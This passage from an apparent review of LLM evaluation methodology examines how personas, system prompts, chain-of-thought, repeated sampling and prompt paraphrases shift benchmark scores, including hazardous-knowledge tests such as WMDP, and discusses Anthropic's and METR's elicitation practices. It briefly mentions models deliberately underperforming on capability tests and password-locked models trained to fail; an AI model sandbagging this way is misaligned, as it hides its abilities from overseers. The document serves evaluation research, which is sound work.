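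The worked example gives a figure of 1.78, but its two averages match GPT-4.1's scores with the original wording, where the gap was widest. The table's figure of 0.949 is based on the averages across both models and all the prompt changes, and it can be reproduced almost exactly from those eight sets of results. The table's figure is therefore the right one for the pooled comparison, and 1.78 overstates the gap.

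Even a correct d is a poor guide to how far a score moved. The gap on WMDP biology was only 2.6 points, but d was 1.22 because the averages within each group differed from one another by only about 2 points. On a test of moral duties, the gap was 4.8 points, but d was only 0.44 because the scores were much more scattered. Researchers can use d to judge whether an effect stands out from the noise, but a developer comparing a score with an indicator score needs the gap in points.

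### Why a lower WMDP score doesn't mean less knowledge

Li and colleagues treat a low WMDP score as reassuring, but in the personality experiment, WMDP was grouped with the safety tests and a lower score was counted as a loss. A low score from a careless persona supports neither reading, because it shows only that the model gave fewer right answers while playing that role.

A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. Suppose it also guesses carelessly on a share c of the questions it does know. Its expected score is

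score = 0.25 + 0.75 × k × (1 − c)

GPT-4.1 scored 73.3% on WMDP chemistry with the neutral prompt, which means it knew about 64% of the answers if it made no careless guesses. With the low-conscientiousness prompt it scored 54.1%. That score would fit a model that knows only 39% of the answers and always tries, or one that still knows 64% but guesses carelessly on two fifths of the questions. Only the second explanation is possible here, at least in outline, because a system prompt doesn't change anything stored in the model, and the score goes back up when the evaluator deletes the prompt.

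Lowering a score with a persona is very different from unlearning, in which developers retrain a model to remove particular knowledge. After successful unlearning, a better prompt shouldn't bring the answers back. But someone looking for hazardous information can undo a persona's effect by leaving the persona out, and for GPT-4.1, reordering the adjectives nearly undid it. The 19.2-point loss would still take the model below the 60% limit that Bowen and colleagues used as an illustration for WMDP chemistry.

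GPT-4.1's results on an ethics test also suggest that it wasn't just guessing. One part of the test asks whether an action is clearly wrong, so guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 71.4% with the neutral prompt and 38.7% with the careless personality. To score that far below chance, it must have preferred the wrong answer on many questions or given replies that the scoring program couldn't score. The researchers suggest that a competent model may do badly under this prompt because it lacks conscientiousness. Models can also deliberately underperform on capability tests, so a low score may not reflect a lack of ability even when the prompt contains no persona.

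### Models that play schoolchildren

A careless personality can lower a score by 17 points. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) tested whether a child's role lowers scores much more. They used reading comprehension so that they could compare the models with real children. They had almost 72,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, drawn from a pool of 750 multiple-choice, true-or-false and checkbox questions about short texts.

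The researchers prompted each model to simulate a fifth-grade student in Norway and to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would. They included a warning that the student "may not always answer correctly". They ran each model three times and averaged the results.

| Who answered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Real pupils | 68.7 |
| Random guessing | 37.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8 |
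| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5 |

All six models scored at least 26.9 points above the children they were supposed to imitate. Since no score can exceed 100%, playing a child can't have lowered any model's score by more than 4.4 points. The more capable models were even less childlike. The real pupils' scores varied widely, while nearly all the simulated pupils got almost everything right. By the researchers' measure, random guessing produced a more realistic spread of scores than any model did.

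The mismatch between the Norwegian texts and the English instructions doesn't seem to explain the failure. When Balog and Bakken translated the instructions into Norwegian, the models still did far better than real pupils.

The models still read like capable adults when told to act like children. The researchers conclude that a persona prompt doesn't restrict what a model knows, but their test supports a slightly narrower claim. The answers were in the texts, so the test measured reading comprehension more than recall. A test of hazardous knowledge might give a different result because it depends on recall and can also trigger refusals.

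Taking information away did lower the scores. Balog and Bakken split the task into two steps. In the first, the model could extract only a limited number of statements from the text, to imitate a young reader's small working memory. In the second, it had to answer from those statements alone, so it no longer had to ignore information it had been given. This brought several models' results closer to those of the real pupils.

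### When a role changes only the style

Models probably play weak students so badly partly because they have been trained to be assistants. Before that training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and the text could come from anyone. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a mixture of many possible speakers. The model's probability for a reply is the average of each speaker's probability of giving it, weighted by how likely that speaker is to be the one talking.

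On an exam, this would let roles change scores a lot. For example, the text before a question could come from an expert who gets 90% of answers right or a beginner who gets 40% right. If the author is 70% likely to be the expert, the model's expected score is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. If a new opening line makes the author 90% likely to be the beginner, the expected score drops to 45%, with no change in what the model has learned.

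Assistant training weakens this link between the text and the speaker by rewarding the model for answering in one consistent voice, whoever the conversation seems to involve. Kang and colleagues compared seven open models before and after such training by having them continue real conversations in place of the human user. Before the training, the models assigned people's actual replies about the same probability as their own, but afterward they assigned them a much lower one. The study measured conversation, not exam scores, so the link to exams is an inference, though it fits the simulated pupils, all of which were assistants. They apparently treated "fifth-grade student" as a description of how to talk and kept answering correctly because their training had rewarded correct answers.

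The careless personality may have lowered GPT-4.1's scores because it can be read as an instruction about how to do the task. A model playing a child can still try hard and get the answer right, but one playing a "negligent" and "careless" worker is supposed to do the job badly. This would explain why "unintelligent" lowered scores so little, though not why reordering the adjectives helped so much, or why the personality hardly affected DeepSeek V3 on most tests. The obvious test would be to compare a careless role with a low-ability role on the same models and questions, using several wordings of each, but nobody has done this yet.

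The pattern also matters when evaluators use a model to stand in for a person. Some capability thresholds concern how much a model could help someone with only basic technical training. To save time, an evaluator might have a second model play that beginner. If the second model behaves like the simulated pupils, its answers will reflect much of the knowledge the beginner is supposed to lack. The test would then show little benefit from the first model's help, even if a real beginner would benefit greatly.

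## System prompts and elicitation methods without a persona

A prompt can change a score without giving the model a role. A company may add rules about safety or style, and an evaluator may ask the model to reason step by step, show it solved questions or give it several attempts. Safety and style rules seem to have little effect on general-knowledge scores, but they can make a model refuse. Reasoning, examples and repeated attempts added 1 to 6 points to the MMLU scores of the leading models in 2023. Better elicitation has made a much larger difference on some longer tasks.

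### General and safety-oriented system prompts

A small experiment for a university course on AI safety compared three system prompts on two open models with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B and RealSafe-R1-8B, which has extra safety training. The shortest prompt asked in a few sentences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Another listed eight principles, such as respect for privacy. The longest gave thirty lines of rules, including a ban on guidance for making weapons. The experimenter also tried every combination of the three and no system prompt, which made eight set-ups per model. Each of the three runs used a fresh sample of 100 MMLU-Pro questions and 400 requests that tested refusals.

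Both models got their best MMLU-Pro score with the shortest prompt, which is weak evidence that short prompts are better. If all eight set-ups were equally good, the same one would still come first for both models one time in eight. Even with 300 questions, the standard error is 2.9 points at 50% accuracy. The experimenter did no significance tests because there were only three runs. The two models also came from different base models, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of safety training.

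There was a problem with the length limit too. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B often ran out of tokens while it was still reasoning, and in one case it had found the right answer but reached the limit just before stating it. The shortest prompt told the model to be concise, which may have helped it finish in time. (The thirty rules asked for brevity as well, but among many other things.)

The effect on refusals was clearer, as every safety prompt made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B refuse toxic requests much more often. Like refusals from safety training, these could hide what a model knows when it is asked open-ended questions about weapons. An evaluator testing ability should therefore leave out the product's safety prompt, or at least compare results with and without it.

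Developers can also use a program to search for a good system prompt. SPRIG, a method published in 2024, assembles prompts from ready-made components, edits them repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best across many kinds of task. Because the winning prompt is chosen for its score, a fair test of it needs questions that weren't used in the search.

### What system prompts change inside a model

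Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much different instructions alter a model's internal processing. They gave 100 general questions to 17 open models, with and without each of 20 system prompts, and compared the models' internal activity layer by layer. Layers are the successive steps in which a model processes text, and these models had between 18 and 80.

For each layer, let X be a table of the activity without a system prompt and Y the activity with one, after subtracting the average from each column. The similarity between them is

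CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA (centred kernel alignment) is 1 when the two tables have the same structure and 0 when they have nothing in common. Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its CKA fell below 0.95. The table gives the average share of altered layers in the 14 smaller models.

| Type of system prompt | Layers altered (%) |
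|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3 |
| Output format | 44.5 |
| Restriction to a subject | 26.2 |
| Safety | 7.3 |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9 |

Safety prompts did not differ significantly from minimal ones, and prompt length didn't explain the pattern. The ordering was the same in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, personas altered 81.5% of the layers, while safety prompts altered 9.1%.

These figures describe changes in the models' representations, not in their exam scores. Usama and Chang found that models with more altered layers also changed their replies more, but they measured this by comparing the wording of the replies. A formatting instruction could alter half the layers without changing the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

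A safety prompt could also have a large effect while altering few layers. CKA responds weakly to small changes, since halving a small change cuts the drop in CKA to about a quarter. Usama and Chang cite earlier research in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled whether it refused. A slight shift along that direction could turn an answer into a refusal, which would fit the jump in refusals in the course experiment.

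Usama and Chang also found that prompts imposing safety rules and a prompt removing all restrictions had almost identical effects across the model's layers, with a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that the model processes both in nearly the same way. But their measure records the size of the change in each layer but not its direction, so two instructions with opposite effects could produce the same measurements.

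### How elicitation methods raise a score

Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to reason step by step, so it can write down intermediate results before it chooses an answer. Suppose the question is how many cells remain from 5 million after three tenfold dilutions. A model that must reply with only a letter has to do the whole calculation at once, but if it can write 500,000, then 50,000, then 5,000, each step is easy. The method should help most with calculations and less with questions that only require recalling a fact.

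Worked examples mattered most for models without assistant training. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains that these models can't handle a question on its own, so evaluators put examples in the prompt to show them what to do. Models with assistant training already respond to questions with answers, so examples help them less.

With repeated sampling, the model answers the same question several times and the evaluator takes the most common answer. This helps when the model is usually right but makes occasional slips. Imagine a test of 100 questions, where the model is right 80% of the time on 70 of them and 20% of the time on the other 30. A single attempt gives an expected score of

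0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

With enough attempts, the vote is right on all 70 of the easier questions. If the model's most common answer to each of the other 30 is wrong, the vote is wrong on all of those, and the score is 70%.

Best-of-N sampling also uses N attempts but keeps the best one. If a model completes a programming task on 20% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This is a realistic measure when the user can run the code and see which version works. Users can't check answers this way on a multiple-choice exam, so marking a question correct if any attempt is correct would mostly reward guessing, as choosing the best persona for each question does.

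### Crossing the human-expert score on MMLU

In December 2023, Google's Gemini Team reported in *Gemini* that Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU, which the benchmark's creators had put at 89.8%. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, but only with a prompting method that had it reason through each question 32 times. If enough attempts agreed on an answer, that answer counted. Otherwise, the method used the model's most likely answer without reasoning. The team chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

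Microsoft researchers then spent a couple of days testing what GPT-4 could do with better prompting. They used Medprompt, a method Microsoft had developed for medical exams. For each question, it selects suitable worked examples that include reasoning, and it combines the answers from several attempts. An extended version, Medprompt+, added simpler prompts and used GPT-4's confidence in each candidate answer to help choose between them. The table combines the Gemini Team's figures with those in Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*.

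| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 reasoned attempts with a fallback | 90.04 | 87.29 |
| Medprompt, 5 attempts | not tested | 89.1 |
| Medprompt, 20 attempts | not tested | 89.56 |
| Medprompt+ | not tested | 90.10 |

GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points with five worked examples and trailed it by almost as much with Google's method. Google's method added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score but only 0.9 to GPT-4's, which suggests that it suited Google's model better. With Medprompt+, GPT-4 led again by 0.06 points. Most of GPT-4's gain came from the first version of Medprompt, and going from 5 attempts to 20 added less than half a point.

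If a developer had used the human-expert level as an indicator score, both models would have scored well below it with five worked examples and just above it with the best prompting. But they exceeded it by only 0.24 and 0.30 points, which is within sampling error. An MMLU score near 90% has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so its 95% interval extends half a point either side. The gains are far too large to be chance, but part of GPT-4's may come from a change of version. Google lists the 86.4% as a previously reported score, while Microsoft's chart labels it as coming from the same release that Microsoft used with Medprompt.

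Anthropic had warned earlier that year that labs ran MMLU in different ways, some using methods known to raise scores. That is a reason to use one method for every model in a ranking. For a safety test, however, the 90% score is more useful because it shows what someone willing to make 32 attempts could get from the model.

### When models began to reason by default

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't tell it to. Microsoft reports that it scored 96.0% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. o1-preview made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4 without using Medprompt's elaborate prompting.

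Some older techniques also stopped working. *From Medprompt to o1* reports that worked examples lowered o1's performance. Combining several attempts could still raise scores, but the gain had to justify the large amount of computing power it used.

The benefit of asking for reasoning has shrunk too. In Brittlebench, a step-by-step instruction added only 1 point to Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on undamaged questions. Some early claims for prompting techniques may also have been too strong. Researchers who tried to replicate claims about several techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, took their results as a sign of a coming replication crisis.

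On the Romanian multiple-choice biology questions in *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025), several models also gained little from worked examples, and some did worse. After seeing the examples, some models began to favour particular answer letters, sometimes letters that had not appeared in the examples. Adding worked examples to a biology exam as routine elicitation could therefore lower the score.

For a reasoning model, how long it is allowed to think matters more. Evaluators can usually choose an effort level or a token limit, and setting either too low can hide ability, as minimal reasoning may have done for GPT-5 in Brittlebench. They should count the replies that reach the token limit and raise the limit if there are more than a handful.

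### Anthropic's missing techniques

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sets out which AI abilities would require the company to strengthen its safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that some of its safety evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting".

The company said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and that it had begun to track such gaps systematically. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adds that the missing techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance, but that the models were still far enough from the thresholds. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, having used the time to improve its elicitation. It lengthened the interval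 between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushing that work.

An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update described the problem less mildly in an online discussion. The employee wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take one across. This defence needs more evidence than the claim that the loss was slight, because it depends on both the size of the loss and the distance to the thresholds. Anthropic gave neither figure in its two public statements.

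Later results show that the loss can be large. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* compares two tests of Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and 0.51 in an earlier test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so the choice of evaluator made ten times as much difference as the new model. The same analysis reports that other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still didn't have dangerous abilities, but the original tests could not have ruled them out.

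These tasks required a model to work through many steps, and the number of attempts may explain part of the RE-Bench gap. A multiple-choice exam leaves less room for elicitation to raise the score, especially when the model already scores 90%.

### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR has published example guidelines for deciding when a model's failure reflects a real limit. They are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without having to do all of that work themselves. METR accounts for this further work because someone may steal or retrain the model, many users will try many prompts, and a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the specific test.

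The evaluator first gives the model at least basic training in following instructions, suitable tools and room to reason. The evaluator then improves the set-up on a practice set of tasks before running the real test. METR sorts the remaining failures into three groups.

| Type of failure | Examples from METR | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious, with an easy fix that works everywhere | refusals, bad formatting, software that cuts off the instructions | fixes it, even during the real test, or counts the attempt as a success |
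| Real, with no obvious fix | faulty reasoning about a technical idea, lack of expertise | tries to fix it on the practice set, then lets failures on the real test stand |
| Trade-off, where a fix for one task may harm another | checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | either treats it as spurious or works on it using the practice set only |

Most of the prompt effects on exam scores, including misread dollar signs and refusals, would be spurious failures by this standard, since an evaluator can correct them without biology expertise. But counting refusals as successes would be too generous on an exam. In the earlier example with 30 refusals, it would raise the score from 56% to 86%. METR wrote the guidelines mainly for longer tasks, and on an exam, asking the refused questions again with a helpful-only model makes more sense.

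The separate practice set guards against choosing a prompt because it happens to suit the test questions, but on a small benchmark it makes the final score less precise. Setting aside half of the 101 text-only virology questions for practice would leave about 50 for the real test, with a standard error of 7 percentage points at 50% accuracy. Practising on similar questions from another source would keep all 101 for the test.

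METR also wants evaluators to look for signs that elicitation has gone wrong. If a model fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor, and if it does much better on the practice set than on the real one, the evaluator may have tailored the set-up too closely to the practice set. Repeating or excluding attempts should not lower the total score, and a large drop would suggest that someone was trying to make the model look weak. METR suggests testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, it should recover the full score without the password.

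At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published them.

### How much effort is enough

No amount of testing can prove that a better prompt doesn't exist. METR accepts this and asks evaluators only to rule out that a known method would predictably help. They don't have to rule out that another team, after trying 100 strategies, would find one that works much better. By that standard, leaving out chain-of-thought prompting in 2024 was a clear failure, but evaluators didn't need to have invented Medprompt before its release.

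A good test should include a serious effort to make the model succeed, because someone with ample resources who stole the model would make one. But the techniques include further training, and Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) notes that there is no clear line between working very hard to bring out an ability and teaching the model something new. Training a model on a few hundred examples to stop it refusing brings out abilities it already has, while training it on a course in virology teaches it new ones, but many cases fall in between. Anthropic said it hoped to define sufficient elicitation more precisely in later versions of the policy.

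As a check, METR recommends having a second team try to beat the first team's score. A small improvement would suggest that the first team had done enough, at least against an opponent with skills and resources similar to the second team's. After a jump like the one from 0.21 to 0.51 on RE-Bench, the first team should keep working on elicitation.

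## Estimating the range of scores across prompts

Besides a model's best performance, an evaluator may want to know how it does across all the prompts someone could reasonably have used, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky choice. This requires a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Estimating that distribution can take far less computation than running the whole benchmark with every prompt.

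### Sampling variance and prompt variance

Suppose an evaluator picks one prompt at random from a set of reasonable ones and runs it on n questions. If the average accuracy is p, the variance of the measured score is approximately

total variance = p(1 − p) / n + between-prompt variance

The first term is the sampling variance from Miller's formula. The second is the variance of the scores the prompts would get with unlimited questions. Only the first term contains n. A prompt that adds 2 points adds them whether the test has 100 questions or 10,000, so a longer test only measures that one prompt's score more precisely.

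The table assumes an accuracy of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sampling error alone (points) | With prompt variance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 101 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The choice of prompt hardly adds to the uncertainty on the small virology test, but it would account for nearly all of the uncertainty on MMLU. An MMLU interval based on sampling error alone would be about five times too narrow.

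To reduce the second term, the evaluator has to average over more prompts. Using m independent prompts divides this variance by m, so ten prompts would cut the standard deviation from 2 points to about 0.6. But if all ten prompts use the same questions, the error from the choice of questions doesn't shrink.

Sadrieh found that one wording helps on some questions and hurts on others. These mixed effects belong to the sampling term, and the second term includes only a prompt's overall advantage.

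Terminology can be confusing here. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) also splits a score's variance in two, for n questions asked k times each:

variance = (μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n

Here μ is the average accuracy and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the model's chance of success. The paper uses "prompt" to mean a benchmark question, so its "between-prompt variance" is variation in difficulty. Both terms shrink as n grows, and neither includes the effect of changing the template.

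### Five thousand paraphrases

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) measured these distributions across 39 tasks and 20 models, using about 6.5 million evaluations. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions, either by rewording the original or by describing the task and then writing new instructions from the description. An annotator checked every paraphrase and accepted 90% of those for LMentry, a set of simple language tasks, and 84% of those for the harder BIG-bench Hard. The other 14 tasks used instructions written by people. All the models are now old. Sixteen were open models with at most 15 billion parameters, and the other four were early OpenAI models.

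Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction raised one model's accuracy by an average of 46 points and lowered that of a smaller model from the same family by 28. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This criterion is easy to meet, because 200 paraphrases make almost 20,000 pairs and only one pair has to disagree for a task to count. Mizrahi and colleagues also measured how well the rankings from all the paraphrases agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard.

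Including the faulty paraphrases barely changed the rankings of the models, so Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that checking paraphrases manually may be unnecessary. This applies only to rankings, because a faulty instruction can lower every model's score without changing the models' order.

### Choosing a summary

How we summarise a distribution of scores can matter as much as the data. For example, a test might have five questions, each asked with four prompts, where a right answer scores 1.

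| Prompt | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

The average score across prompts is 60% and the maximum is 80%. The model gets each question right under at least one prompt, but it gets only 20% of the questions right under every prompt.

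Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum for someone building a product around one fixed prompt, who can look for the best one in advance. They recommend the average for developers presenting a new model, because it shows how well the model copes with different wordings. For a product that has to handle many kinds of request, they combine the two:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

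On a rhyming task, the open model Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best prompt but averaged 17% over all prompts, for a combined score of about 32%. Across the LMentry tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on Google's T5 when each used its best prompt, but scored lower on average.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting the average along with the stricter measure, "reliable capability" (right under every paraphrase), and the looser one, "latent capability" (right under at least one). "Latent capability" is too generous a name on a multiple-choice exam, where lucky guesses raise the score, just as they do when the best persona is picked for each question.

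For a test of dangerous knowledge, the highest score any single prompt gets on the whole test is the summary closest to what a determined person could achieve, since that person would drop prompts that worked badly. It is also the hardest of these summaries to estimate reliably.

### How PromptEval works

Running 100 prompts on every question takes 100 times as much compute as a normal evaluation. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu et al., 2024) introduced PromptEval, which tests a small share of the question-prompt pairs and predicts the results for the rest. It estimates the whole distribution of scores across prompts, whereas FormatSpread looks for the highest and lowest scores.

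1. The program chooses which pairs to test. It takes one of the prompts it has tested least, gives it one of the least-used questions that this prompt hasn't had yet, and repeats until the budget runs out. Every prompt and every question then gets about the same number of tests.

2. It fits a model in which each prompt has a strength t and each question a difficulty d:

   chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − d))

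The chance is 50% if strength and difficulty are equal, and 73% if the prompt's strength is 1 higher. This is the Rasch model, which educational researchers use to estimate the ability of pupils who answered different questions.

3. It fills in the missing results. Suppose a prompt got 14 of 20 tested questions right, and the model predicts an average of 65% on the 80 untested ones. The estimated score is (14 + 80 × 0.65) / 100, or 66%.

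4. It sorts the estimated scores of all the prompts and reads off the quantiles. Maia Polo and colleagues take the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert in writing prompts could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the result for someone with no such experience.

More advanced versions also use features of the prompts, such as line breaks and colons, so that results for one prompt help predict results for similar prompts. These versions gave the best estimates of the full distribution.

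Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate quantiles for 100 templates on MMLU using only as many tests as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations. Across their three benchmarks, they needed two to four times as many tests as one such evaluation. An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average, so two evaluations come to roughly five questions per template. The median was often accurate with only 200 tests in total, usually less than a hundredth of the number needed to run every template on every question. The extreme quantiles needed more tests, including the high quantiles that matter most in a search for dangerous abilities.

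The method also assumes that a strong prompt is strong on every question. Sadrieh's results suggest this is often false. Much of the error should cancel when the program adds up a prompt's score, but the estimates are mathematically guaranteed to converge on the truth only if the statistical model is correct.

The researchers ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. When scores were averaged over the subjects, their range across templates was fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, most models had an average range of around 10 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the range of 100 scores is about five standard deviations, so 10 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2, some of which is noise. A specialised test of virology or chemistry probably behaves more like one subject than like MMLU as a whole.

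PromptEval also works for grading prompts. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its grading instructions, the ranking of four similar models changed with 36% of them.

### Newer ways to separate the causes

Later methods estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each cause. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses generalised linear mixed models. Like the Rasch model, these can estimate each question's difficulty, and they also divide the total variance among its sources. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the work, explains that common ways of analysing benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty.

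*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sorts the sources of variation by whether averaging within one test design reduces them. Averaging works for variation from questions, prompt wordings and repeated replies, but not for changes of model, scoring method or temperature (the setting for how random the replies are). For these changes, the paper recommends comparing several designs or reporting the effects next to the score.

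The raw variation between measured scores overstates the effect of the prompts, because some of it comes from randomness in the replies. *p1* (2026) estimates the variance due to prompts by subtracting the variance among replies from the total. System prompts caused much more variance than random differences between replies did on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, but less on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore try more prompts on a test like IFBench and collect more replies per prompt on one like AIME.

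Other measures don't need an answer key. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) split the variation in replies into three parts: what the user wants, how the user phrases it, and leftover randomness. They rephrased prompts by translating them through several languages and back into English. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones usually responded more to what the user wanted, but the improvement was uneven and often modest. This method counts a model as consistent even if it gives the same wrong answer to every phrasing, so it can't replace measuring accuracy.

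### The best of many prompts

Trying more prompts raises the best score even if no prompt is special. If K prompts are independent and their true scores follow a bell curve, then

expected best score = average + c × standard deviation between prompts

where c is about 1.54 for 10 prompts and 2.51 for 100. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 10 prompts should be about 3 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 5. Ten times the work therefore adds only 2 points. In practice the gain may be smaller. A hundred slight variations on one template behave like fewer than a hundred independent prompts, and the scores may be lopsided, as with GPT-4o in the separator experiment, where a few characters did far worse than the rest.

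Measured scores also contain noise, and a search picks out prompts that had good luck. Let P be the between-prompt variance and N the variance of the noise that differs from prompt to prompt. Then the best prompt's gain over the average is

apparent gain = c × √(P + N)

real gain = c × P / √(P + N)

The next table keeps the 2-point standard deviation between prompts and assumes 50% accuracy. It also assumes that half of the sampling variance affects all prompts equally because they share the same questions.

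| Questions | Prompts tried | Apparent gain (points) | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

On the short test, the highest-scoring of 100 prompts scores 10 points above average, but its true advantage is only 2.5 points. The noise also makes the evaluator miss the best prompt, whose true advantage would be about 5 points. On the long test, both problems nearly disappear.

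Experiments confirm that chance often decides which prompt comes first. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeated a comparison of prompts under different random conditions. Even with 200 examples, the prompt that won most often typically came first in no more than 60% of the runs. The winner could change even when the full rankings agreed quite well, since the leading prompts may have very similar scores.

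The usual remedy is to test the chosen prompt on a held-out set of questions, as in METR's guidelines. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this whenever someone reports a maximum score. It removes the upward bias from choosing a prompt that scored highest partly by luck. But the search may have missed a better prompt, so the held-out score may still underestimate the best the model can do.

Evaluators also have to decide how to divide the budget between prompts and questions. With 250 tests, they could try 25 prompts on 10 questions each or 5 prompts on 50 questions each. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) describes a search program that sets the number of questions per prompt based on how noisy the task is, then scores the chosen prompt on a separate pool of questions. Using more questions per prompt makes each comparison more reliable but leaves fewer rounds for trying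 new prompts.

### Which prompts count as plausible

These estimates apply to a particular set of prompts, and Maia Polo and colleagues list how to choose that set as an open question. FormatSpread tested only layouts that people might plausibly write, while Brittlebench included badly damaged text, so their results describe very different situations.

How sensitive a model appears depends heavily on how the prompt is changed. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the probability of a model's reply to one prompt changes under an equivalent prompt. Its index averages the size of this change over all pairs of prompts, on a logarithmic scale and per token of the reply. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the index was 1.11 for changes of template, which means that the probability typically changed by a factor of about three per token, and 0.11 for paraphrases, a change of about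 12% per token. An evaluator who tried only one kind of change could therefore find the model either steady or very sensitive, depending on which kind they chose.

On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect of any single kind of change for six of the eight models. The right mix of prompts therefore depends on the type of test. All eight models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

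Deciding whether two prompts mean the same thing can also be difficult. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) had models write nine variations of each of 11,469 trivia questions, told them to keep the meaning, and filtered the results. One original question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and its variation asks at which "geographical location". The model answered the variation with "Sudan's confluence" and was marked wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum. But the variation no longer asks for a city, so at least part of this failure comes from the question.

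*Hidden Measurement Error* sets a stricter rule, under which prompts belong to the same set only if the task, benchmark content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method stay the same. Adding "think step by step" creates a different test under this rule. The rule makes between-prompt variance easier to interpret, but it excludes some of the changes that raise scores most, so an evaluator studying maximum ability would have to examine those separately. Kunievsky and Evans define prompt equivalence relative to the judgement of a stated evaluator.

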